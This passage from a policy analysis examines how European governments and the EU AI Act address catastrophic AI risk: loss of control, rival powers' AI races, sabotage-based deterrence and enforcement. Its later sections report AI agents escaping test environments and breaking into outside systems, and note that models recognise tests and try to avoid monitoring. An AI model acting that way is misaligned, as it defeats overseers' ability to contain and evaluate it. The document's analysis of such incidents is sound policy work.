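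The Dutch method is closer to the British one. In a 2022 national risk analysis, a network of Dutch research institutes scored scenarios for their likelihood and for their impact on six national interests, including physical safety, economic security and social and political stability. An unprecedented worldwide event would also be hard to score with this method, because the analysts would have no past cases to estimate its likelihood from.

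In its annual outlook of December 2025, Denmark's military intelligence service judged with unusual bluntness that the United States was using its economic power, including threats of high tariffs, to get its way, and that Washington no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. The judgement was about American policy in general, but it matters for AI because Europeans rely on American models and cloud services.

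The EU's cybersecurity agency has had to revise its expectations about AI quickly. In November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it ranked "artificial intelligence abuse" last among ten threats to expect by 2030. In its 2025 threat report, it wrote that AI-supported phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, reportedly accounted for over 80 per cent of social engineering seen worldwide by early that year.

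EU law mentions loss of control more clearly than these strategies do. Recital 110 of the AI Act names it but does not indicate how likely it is.

### The sources compared

The table shows which dangers appear in the main British sources, the EU recital and the international scientific report. A dash means that press accounts of a speech, or a minister's description of a document, do not mention the danger.

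| Source | AI-assisted hacking | Chemical or biological weapons | Manipulation | Foreign suppliers | Loss of control | Likelihood or impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register, 2026 | Yes | Listed as attacks, with or without AI | Interference in democracy listed | Global supply chains, as a chronic risk | No separate entry | Both, but not for AI itself |
| Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 | Yes | Engineering biology, as a separate risk | Disinformation, as a separate risk | Dominance of global technology companies | No separate entry | No scores |
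| Science department's AI risk register | – | – | – | – | Yes | None made public by the minister |
| MI5 speech, 2025 | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes, as a future risk | Neither |
| MI5 speech, 2026 | Yes | Yes, the greatest misuse concern | Yes | – | AI "a risk in itself" | Neither |
| MI6 speech, 2026 | Yes | Yes | A fake call transcript, blamed on Russia | – | Yes | "Potentially catastrophic" impact |
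| AI Act, Recital 110 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Neither |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a main topic | Yes | No overall probability |

Officials score the dangers that emergency planners already know, such as cyberattacks and pandemics, and AI affects those scores only indirectly. They describe loss of control over AI without scoring it. The British government's speeches suggest more concern about this danger than its scores do, but neither is a reliable guide to how worried it is, because the speeches contain no probabilities and the government keeps its fuller assessment secret.

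Written assessments and strategies treat dependence on foreign suppliers as a danger, but intelligence chiefs hardly mention it in their reported warnings about AI. Dependence is easier to plan for, since a government can count its foreign cloud contracts and budget for alternatives.

### Are officials more alarmed than the scientists?

Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, after McCallum's first speech but several months before the summer's AI break-ins and the MI5 and MI6 speeches of October and December, so some of the difference in tone reflects newer evidence.

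The report found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI for hacking, but it left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. AI-generated ransomware and ready-made AI tools were on sale in underground markets, according to ASIS International's summary of the report. McCallum described AI as "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders", also without saying who would win. Metreweli was more alarmed and told her audience to prepare for "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption".

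Officials and scientists hold similar views on biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues took seriously the uncertainty that had led companies to add safeguards. McCallum went further and ranked biological weapons above every other misuse of AI. His ranking is plausible even if an attack is unlikely, because a contagious virus could kill far more people than a bomb or a hacked power station.

Officials seem more worried about manipulation than the scientists are. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI-written text could change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that documented real-world use for manipulation was not yet widespread. The British government still added interference in democracy to its risk register in 2026. It had reasons beyond AI, since hostile states can spread disinformation without it.

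Bengio and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of early 2026 lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but were improving in relevant ones such as working autonomously. They also reported that models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. The break-ins of 2026 weakened the case for treating the danger as remote, although they did not meet the group's strict definition of lost control because people could still stop the systems involved.

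McCallum took a similar view in 2025, that the danger was uncertain and worth studying. A House of Lords Library briefing for members of parliament's upper chamber likewise described theoretical ways in which humans could lose control of AI, and called both the likelihood and the impact uncertain. The public risk register differs because officials must give each risk a single rating, whereas scientists who disagree can publish the whole range of their views. Officials have so far published no rating for loss of control.

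## Does Europe fear that a rival power will build AI it cannot control?

European officials worry about losing control of AI and about Russia and China, but they seldom connect the two worries in public. In a 2025 speech, the head of MI5 discussed AI that might evade human oversight, but the passage, quoted by the House of Lords Library, names no country. Recital 110 of the AI Act lists problems of control without tying them to any state. The fear that a rival government will lose control of its own AI comes mainly from think tanks and academic researchers.

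### Four different threats

A warning about a rival's AI may refer to any of these:

- A rival uses AI that works as intended against Europe. Russian military hackers might use a model to break into a German hospital network.
- A rival steals or copies a model. Chinese spies might take the weights from an American or European company and run the model without its safeguards.
- A rival loses control of its own system. A Chinese laboratory might train a model that copies itself onto servers abroad and that nobody can shut down.
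- One power gains lasting dominance. The United States might develop superintelligence first and then dictate terms to every other country.

Reducing one threat can make another worse. If Chinese developers learned to control their most capable models perfectly, the models could no longer escape, but the Chinese government could use them against Europe more effectively.

Official European texts deal mostly with hostile use. The heads of MI5 and MI6 have described how states and terrorists use or might use AI. The AI Act also requires companies to protect their most capable models against hackers, and its preamble mentions model theft. RAND Europe warns that such protection may not stop thieves from taking model weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and users can remove some of its safeguards with a little further training.

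It is mainly researchers who write about whether AI could give one power lasting dominance. European governments write about dependence on foreign suppliers, which is a milder worry because a government can change suppliers. The Commission's 2025 AI Continent Action Plan mentions the possibility of AGI but is mainly about investment and industry. According to RAND Europe, the EU's main security and defence strategy, the Strategic Compass, does not treat AGI as a distinct challenge.

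### China, Russia and the United States

Of Europe's rivals, only China has models close to the best, so it is the most likely to build AI it cannot control. RAND Europe notes that China's government wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that its top leaders discussed AGI at a Politburo meeting in April 2023.

Russia has a weak AI industry, so it is more likely to attack Europe with models made by others than to lose control of a leading model of its own. But it could still make an AI race more dangerous. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, suggest that a country in Russia's position might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

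The United States is an ally, but it has the strongest models and most of the computing power, so an American company may be the most likely to lose control of an advanced system. In October 2026, a representative of OpenAI, which is American, could not reassure British members of parliament about runaway systems.

Some Europeans worry more that Washington has too much control over American AI. According to Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, the American government cut off European access to Anthropic's latest models on 12 June 2026. Later that month, Euronews published an opinion article titled *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026). Such a cut-off depends on a government that can tell its companies what to do, which is the opposite of lost control.

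### Would a rival's race endanger Europe?

The case for European action against a runaway foreign AI rests on four premises:

1. Rivals are near the frontier of what AI can do.
2. Racing weakens their precautions.
3. An accident abroad would reach Europe.
4. Europe can change the outcome.

All four claims have to be true. If the first three are true but the last is false, the danger is real and Europe can only prepare for it.

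**Rivals are near the frontier.** The evidence for this is good in China's case. Hendrycks and Khoja report that analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think the United States and China are probably only months apart.

The best objection to this fear is that China may not be racing to build superintelligence. In Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026), Marielle Düh argues that Beijing is focusing more on getting AI into wide use and on global influence than on building superintelligence first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who similarly contends that there is no real race between the United States and China yet. RAND Europe also found that Chinese officials talk less about winning a race than about economic benefits.

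This objection weakens the claim that China is racing, but a Chinese company could build a model it cannot control even if its government mainly wants better factories.

**Racing weakens precautions.** RAND Europe says competitors may shorten their testing and relax safeguards to save time. American leaders talk as if they are in a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argues that policymakers need to recognise the less familiar risk that such a race could lead humanity to lose control of AI altogether.

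A mathematical model suggests why the fear of disaster might not slow anyone down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. A state that considers a nuclear first strike weighs up four things: the value of winning (V), the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons (π), the damage if the enemy strikes back (D) and the cost of acting (I). Striking and waiting are equally attractive when:

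πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which gives V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose that a state loses 1 unit by striking, has a 50 per cent chance of success, and loses another 100 units to retaliation if the strike fails. It gains from striking only if winning is worth more than 102 units. That threshold rises to 202 if the loss from retaliation is 200, and to 910 if the loss stays at 100 but the chance of success falls to 10 per cent. Greater danger therefore makes a nuclear power more cautious.

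In the model's AGI race, the damage from a catastrophe (D) does not affect a state's decision whether to wait. Waiting does not make a catastrophe any less likely, because the state's rival may cause one anyway, and the state would suffer the same damage either way.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that waiting does nothing to reduce the risk. A state that slowed down might ease the pressure on its rival to hurry. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race as a "trust dilemma" instead of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side does best if both hold back, and races only because it doubts that the other will. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game between two states to argue that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues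 in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

China's official statements are another reason for doubt. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed in 2023, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that raised the possibility of AI copying itself, seeking power and trying to take control from people. A government that expects such dangers has reason to be cautious whatever its rivals do. But American companies have also issued grave warnings while continuing to build AI, so statements alone show little about how a Chinese laboratory would behave under pressure.

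**An accident abroad would reach Europe.** Software crosses borders more easily than most hazards. A model that copied itself onto servers in Frankfurt would be as capable there as in Shanghai, whereas fallout from the Chernobyl reactor in 1986 thinned out as it spread across the continent. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, even its allies would have good reason to be alarmed.

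However, the House of Lords Library notes that the harm would depend on the system's capabilities and goals. Some experts think that a system with control over weapons or financial systems could threaten human existence. A system that wrecked the power grid of one Chinese province would be a disaster there, but Europe would mainly feel it through delayed deliveries and higher prices. A rival's uncontrolled AI would therefore seriously harm Europe in the catastrophic cases, but not in many smaller accidents.

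The claim that **Europe can change the outcome** is the hardest of the four to defend. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and foreign companies want to sell to Europe's consumers. Both facts give European governments bargaining power in principle, but RAND Europe thinks geopolitical sensitivities limit how far they can use it in practice. Europe could also try to persuade other governments, as the Finnish and Norwegian leaders did with their joint appeal in September 2026, but persuasion works only if those leading the race want to cooperate.

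### RAND Europe's proposed preparedness report

*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* is a detailed study of what such a race might mean for Europe. RAND Europe published it in December 2025 with the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The researchers reviewed about 300 publications between July and November 2025, and the core of the review covered only publications in English. To judge when AGI might arrive, they compared existing forecasts and then checked whether a lack of computing power, data or better algorithms was likely to stop progress.

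The researchers found no clear obstacle before 2030. Each year, training compute had grown about fivefold, training data about 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. They concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, "or even earlier". Rapid progress in 2026 makes the early dates look more likely than they did when the researchers finished their review.

The researchers were less certain about the effects. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add only 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years, while others expected growth of well over 10 per cent a year. Some writers compare the military power of a state with AGI to that of the American-led coalition that crushed Iraq's large army in 1991. Critics reply that Iraq also lost because of poor training, low morale and isolation. The researchers concluded that neither explosive growth nor an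 upset in the military balance was inevitable, but that Europe should plan for both.

To assess how well Europe had prepared, the researchers looked at three things:

- how well governments understand what advanced AI can do
- what resources and bargaining power Europe has
- whether its policies are clear, properly funded and joined up

Europe did poorly on each. For example, EU start-ups attracted only 6 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI, and the EU's AI Office began with a budget of €46 million, less than half the British institute's. The researchers also found that many European policymakers depended on outside sources for information because Europe had no leading AI companies of its own.

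*AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*, by the Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures. In "Plateau", progress slows, and in "Takeoff", AI systems automate their own improvement. Between these extremes are "Big AI", in which a few companies control the market, "Arms Race", in which the United States and China compete, and "Diplomacy", in which countries cooperate. The Centre identified twenty policies that would work in all five. This is a sensible way to plan when nobody knows which future is coming, although it may exclude measures that are vital in one future and wasteful in the others.

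RAND Europe recommended that the Commission's president order an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. A respected figure would lead a team of AI researchers, economists, lawyers and security experts, on salaries competitive with those at private companies. The team would ideally finish within six months and present its findings to the European Council.

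The researchers chose questions for the team to answer. These include which uses of AI need full European control, and where a foreign supplier is good enough. The team would also consider what should trigger emergency decision-making, perhaps models that can work alone on tasks that take a month, and what Europe would do if AGI arrived very quickly. The report would also say which decisions belong to Brussels and which to national governments. Dividing them is harder for AGI than it was for the Draghi report, because so many of the relevant powers concern defence and intelligence.

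A report cannot make governments act, and RAND Europe acknowledges that many of Draghi's recommendations remain unimplemented. But it argues that an authoritative report gives leaders common facts and political cover. In September 2026 a group of independent experts finished *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which covers some of the same topics. No government or EU institution commissioned it, so it lacks the political backing that RAND Europe considered essential. It also leaves out military AI.

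### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

RAND Europe also discusses a harsher response to a rival's progress. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The idea works as follows:

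1. One state moves towards superintelligence. The most plausible route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.
2. Its rivals fear that it will gain weapons they cannot resist, perhaps including a defence against their nuclear missiles. They may also fear that it will lose control of what it builds.
3. They cannot rely on its promises to use the system peacefully, so they prepare to disrupt the project.
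4. They begin with limited measures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder that starts with cyberattacks and "model poisoning", meaning the deliberate corruption of a model, and ends with the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.
5. The leading state expects all this and avoids the riskiest methods, or agrees to inspections.

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that a company in Texas has put AI systems in charge of designing its next model, with hardly any human researchers involved. Chinese hackers corrupt the training run, destroying two months' work, and Beijing warns that it will go further if the company tries again. The American government now has to choose between continuing under threat and negotiating.

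Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas this kind of sabotage would come before the rival had finished its system. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue it is feasible because advanced AI needs huge, hot data centres that are hard to hide or put underground, and because most laboratories have poor security. The proposal also includes measures to keep the contest under control, such as data centres far from cities, clear warnings about each step of escalation and mutual inspections.

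Critics doubt that states would notice the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis thinks that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years, and that intelligence agencies would be spying on their rivals' AI projects anyway. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, adds that China might follow American research accurately and still fail to predict its effects. Even if spies copied a laboratory's plans, they could not tell from them whether the next model will transform warfare.

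A second worry is escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race but warns that better protection against hackers could leave states with only missile strikes to threaten. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues doubt that the threat would work at all, because a state that gives up its project loses the same thing it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue.

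Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of escalation comes from the race itself, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. They add that repeated sabotage would slow a determined rival and force it to spend money on protection. The first point is fair, but it doesn't show that a public policy of sabotage would make matters safer. A government that has announced it will attack may feel obliged to attack on poor evidence. The second point is more persuasive, although it describes delaying a rival more than deterring one.

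The threshold for sabotage is also unclear. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence can work despite some vagueness. They note that the United States has never defined exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested the threshold by shutting down its power grid.

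But a power cut is obvious, while the change from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them could be gradual. A laboratory that kept two people on the payroll to approve the AI's decisions might claim that it had not crossed the line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, says that outsiders must be able to detect some level of progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent systems smarter than people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held very different views of how destructive the bomb was. Leaders do hold very different views of superintelligence, and one who thinks it is hype will not understand why a rival would risk war over it.

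### Could a European government use this strategy?

No European government appears to have publicly endorsed deterrence by sabotage. Britain and France would be the most likely to consider it, since both have nuclear weapons, capable intelligence services and military hackers. If security at the laboratories is as poor as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, either country could probably disrupt a single training run. The Netherlands could delay new data centres by blocking sales of ASML's machines, but this would not stop computers already in use.

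Keeping up the threat for years would be much harder. A state would need to watch every leading project, break into each one again after it improved its defences, and withstand retaliation. China could answer a British cyberattack with trade restrictions or a larger attack of its own.

Sabotaging an American project would make even less sense, because European governments rely on the United States for defence, and their hospitals and tax offices use American cloud services. A European attack on an American data centre could interrupt those services and break up NATO, so a threat to attack one would not be credible except perhaps in the face of imminent catastrophe. The EU itself could hardly take part, because national security is the responsibility of its member states.

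The strategy might still harm Europe even if European governments do not adopt it. If the United States and China began to sabotage each other's AI projects, an American company's data centre in Ireland or Finland could become a target.

### How middle powers fare in an AI race

Britain, France, Germany and the other European states are middle powers in AI. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) works out what such countries could do if superpowers raced to superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, one of its co-authors, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

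Their model is a strategic argument that rests on three main assumptions. First, no international agreement stops dangerous AI development. Second, AI systems take over the main work of AI research, so the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest and its lead keeps growing. Third, that country can turn its lead into overwhelming military power.

On these assumptions, the race ends in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world permanently, a superpower that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader, or people lose control of the AI and may die out.

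Middle powers have few good options in any of these cases. Countries with a critical role in making chips, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, could delay the race, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within "a handful of years". A nuclear-armed country could threaten to use its weapons, but it would struggle to say exactly what would trigger them. It also could not escalate gradually, so its rivals might not believe the threat. If Britain announced that it would launch a nuclear missile when a Chinese model became too capable, China would reasonably ask what level of capability Britain meant, and whether Britain would carry out a threat that would lead to its own destruction.

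This leaves what the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that its patron wins. The patron must build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a devastating war, and then respect its ally's independence even though it no longer needs to. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the wager would succeed only about 24 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent is only illustrative, but an alliance that looks safe at each step could still be a poor bet overall.

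The conclusions depend on the assumptions, and the second and third are open to dispute. A country with better AI would still need factories, electricity, soldiers and time to test new weapons. RAND Europe notes that new technologies have rarely produced sudden and decisive military advantages. Caudron, a Belgian writer on technology, argues that no superpower could use AI for military or economic domination without bringing down the world order it depends on. This claim is too strong, because a government might do it anyway, or might expect to survive the damage better than others.

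Other writers accept that one power may come to dominate but think its allies could do more to protect themselves. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting …* expects American companies to develop superintelligence and considers a future in which the United States produces 99 per cent of the world's output. It advises democratic middle powers to use their leverage over Washington while it still needs their help against China, and to keep their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In Europe, the advice on nuclear weapons applies only to Britain and France.

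The United States could also make the wager less risky for its allies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might reassure governments that fear "trampling", in which an AI-enabled superpower threatens their country's survival. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI systems, or use hardware to prevent those systems from having certain abilities. European governments would need some way to check that the instructions were real and that a later president could not remove them.

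The follow-up paper *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* rejects the wager and proposes that middle powers form a coalition, with trade restrictions and escalating penalties for countries that continue dangerous research. It suggests that this would work best early, before a superpower believes that victory is close enough to justify almost any economic cost.

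The model covers in less detail a future in which AI stops improving before it can automate its own research. Middle powers would still face new weapons and mass manipulation. They would also lose diplomatic influence if American or Chinese companies automated large parts of their economies. A German government that needed a foreign company's AI to keep its factories running would find it hard to oppose that company's home country, even if nobody built superintelligence or lost control of an AI.

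## What can the EU's AI Act do about catastrophic risk?

The EU cannot order an American or Chinese company to stop building a model, but it can set conditions for selling one in Europe. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. The rules that bear on catastrophic risk are a smaller set that covers the most capable models.

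### Which models do the strictest rules cover?

The strictest rules cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) of the European Commission's text ties that risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve.

The European Commission expects the set of covered models to change as the technology advances and society adapts to it (*General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). This makes sense for dangers like fake invoices, which banks can learn to detect, but less sense for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make a contagious virus in 2026 will be just as dangerous in 2028, even if many better models exist by then.

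A model's abilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 also contains a numerical test. In the amended text published by the European Commission, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the Commission's guidelines use a figure a hundred times lower, 10^23, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

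Engineers estimate the number of operations with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Above 10^25? |
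|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The test is easy to apply, but it can miss capable models. Many developers now build models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 671 billion parameters, used 37 billion of them for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, although V3 was among the best open-weight models of its day.

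Better algorithms widen the gap. If they improve threefold each year, the rate RAND Europe found, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about 1.1 × 10^24 operations two years later. Some models also give better answers when they work on a question for longer, but the test ignores computing power used after training.

The test can also cover too many models. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so each year more models that are no longer exceptional exceed the threshold. That growth is a reason to raise the threshold, although better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The legislators expected to adjust it for such changes and to add direct measures of ability, according to Recital 111 as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, but it was still 10^25 after the amendments of July 2026.

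The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria it considers, including the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Designation could fill most of the gaps in the numerical threshold if someone outside the company knows what the model can do.

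### What must the companies do?

A company has to notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of these models. Article 55 then gives it four main duties:

- It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- It must report serious incidents to the authorities, within deadlines that the Code of Practice sets out.
- It must protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against theft and hacking.

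Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) offered more detailed answers in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission had appointed them as independent experts to lead the nine months of drafting. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they meet their legal duties.

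Companies that follow the chapter must always assess four risks, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control
- offensive hacking, which the Code calls "cyber offence"
- harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to mislead voters on a large scale

They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the assessment as a series of steps that a company takes before each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. Suppose a company wants to release a model that is unusually good at biology:

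1. The company identifies what could go wrong. It considers what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and which tools and systems it will have access to. One danger on its list is that the model might help a novice make a known virus.
2. It measures the risk. It might ask 100 people with no laboratory training to plan the work, and give half of them the model. If 5 of the 50 without the model produce a workable plan, and 15 of the 50 with it do, the model has raised the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent. The company then estimates how likely a real attack would be and how many people it could kill.
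3. It accepts or rejects the risk by comparing the result with limits that it set in advance, leaving a margin for error. If its limit was a success rate of 20 per cent, the risk is unacceptable.
4. It reduces the risk and tests again. It might remove virology papers from the training data or block dangerous questions, and then hire experts to try to get around the block. It should not release the model until every risk is acceptable.

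This is a sensible procedure, but the company sets the limits itself. A cautious company with a limit of 15 per cent and a bolder one with a limit of 35 per cent could get the same result from the same model and make opposite decisions. A company that is losing customers to a rival has a reason to choose a higher limit.

Loss of control is harder to measure than how much a model helps someone make a virus. A company can't test for it in a controlled trial with volunteers, so it has to look for warning signs, such as a model's attempts to avoid monitoring. Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence, because models increasingly recognise tests.

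Most leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies that refused still have to obey the Act and persuade the AI Office that their own methods are good enough.

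### What can the Commission do to a company that fails?

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to do the following:

- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so
- request measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
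- request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026)

The Commission's power to evaluate AI models is unusually strong. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), inspectors can ask for a model's weights, source code and the infrastructure that runs it, as well as all the access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logs that would record what the inspectors do. Otherwise, the company could see which questions the inspectors had asked and train its model to answer them well.

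Ordinary proceedings are slow. Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can act sooner and keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and evidence appears to show a breach of the Act.

The AI Act's wording on withdrawals is weak. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission "may request" a withdrawal, and a company that ignores the request faces a fine. A company that earns €30 billion a year, including €6 billion in Europe, could be fined at most €900 million, so leaving the European market for a year would cost it more than paying once. The Commission could presumably fine it again if it continued, and few large companies would want an open fight with a regulator. But a company that thought it was months away from superintelligence might decide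 the fine was worth paying.

The Commission also has few people to do the work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. According to Pisonero Hernández, a reporter for Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise it on testing models, and can hire outside experts for particular evaluations.

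### How has the Commission used its powers so far?

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office relied on technical discussions with companies until August 2026 and still regards them as its "first tool of choice". Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

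The Commission confirmed a week later that it had written to more than 30 companies. Its questions covered how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. The Commission also wrote to companies that had failed to publish summaries of their training data.

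The Commission's language became harsher as more AI systems broke into outside organisations' computers. On 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

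In October the Commission turned to two of the summer's break-ins, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), summarising Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. At a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, Virkkunen said that one topic of the first requests was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

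Accounts of enforcement up to early December 2026 mention no fine, compulsory evaluation, withdrawal or recall. The regulator had held its new powers for only four months. But in September, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that information requests alone would not enforce the Act (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

The Commission has also been slow to learn about incidents, which limits the usefulness of its power to demand documents. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library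 of software components.

### What did the Digital Omnibus change?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, barely changed the rules on systemic risk. It mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that includes tools for hiring staff or marking exams. Most of these rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, from August 2028. The amendments also reduced paperwork for smaller companies and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

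The AI Office now also enforces the Act for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. This could help the office see how a model behaves inside a product, but it also adds work such as checking for mislabelled deepfakes to a small office that already has to watch for AI agents that escape human control.

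### A model for hospitals and spies

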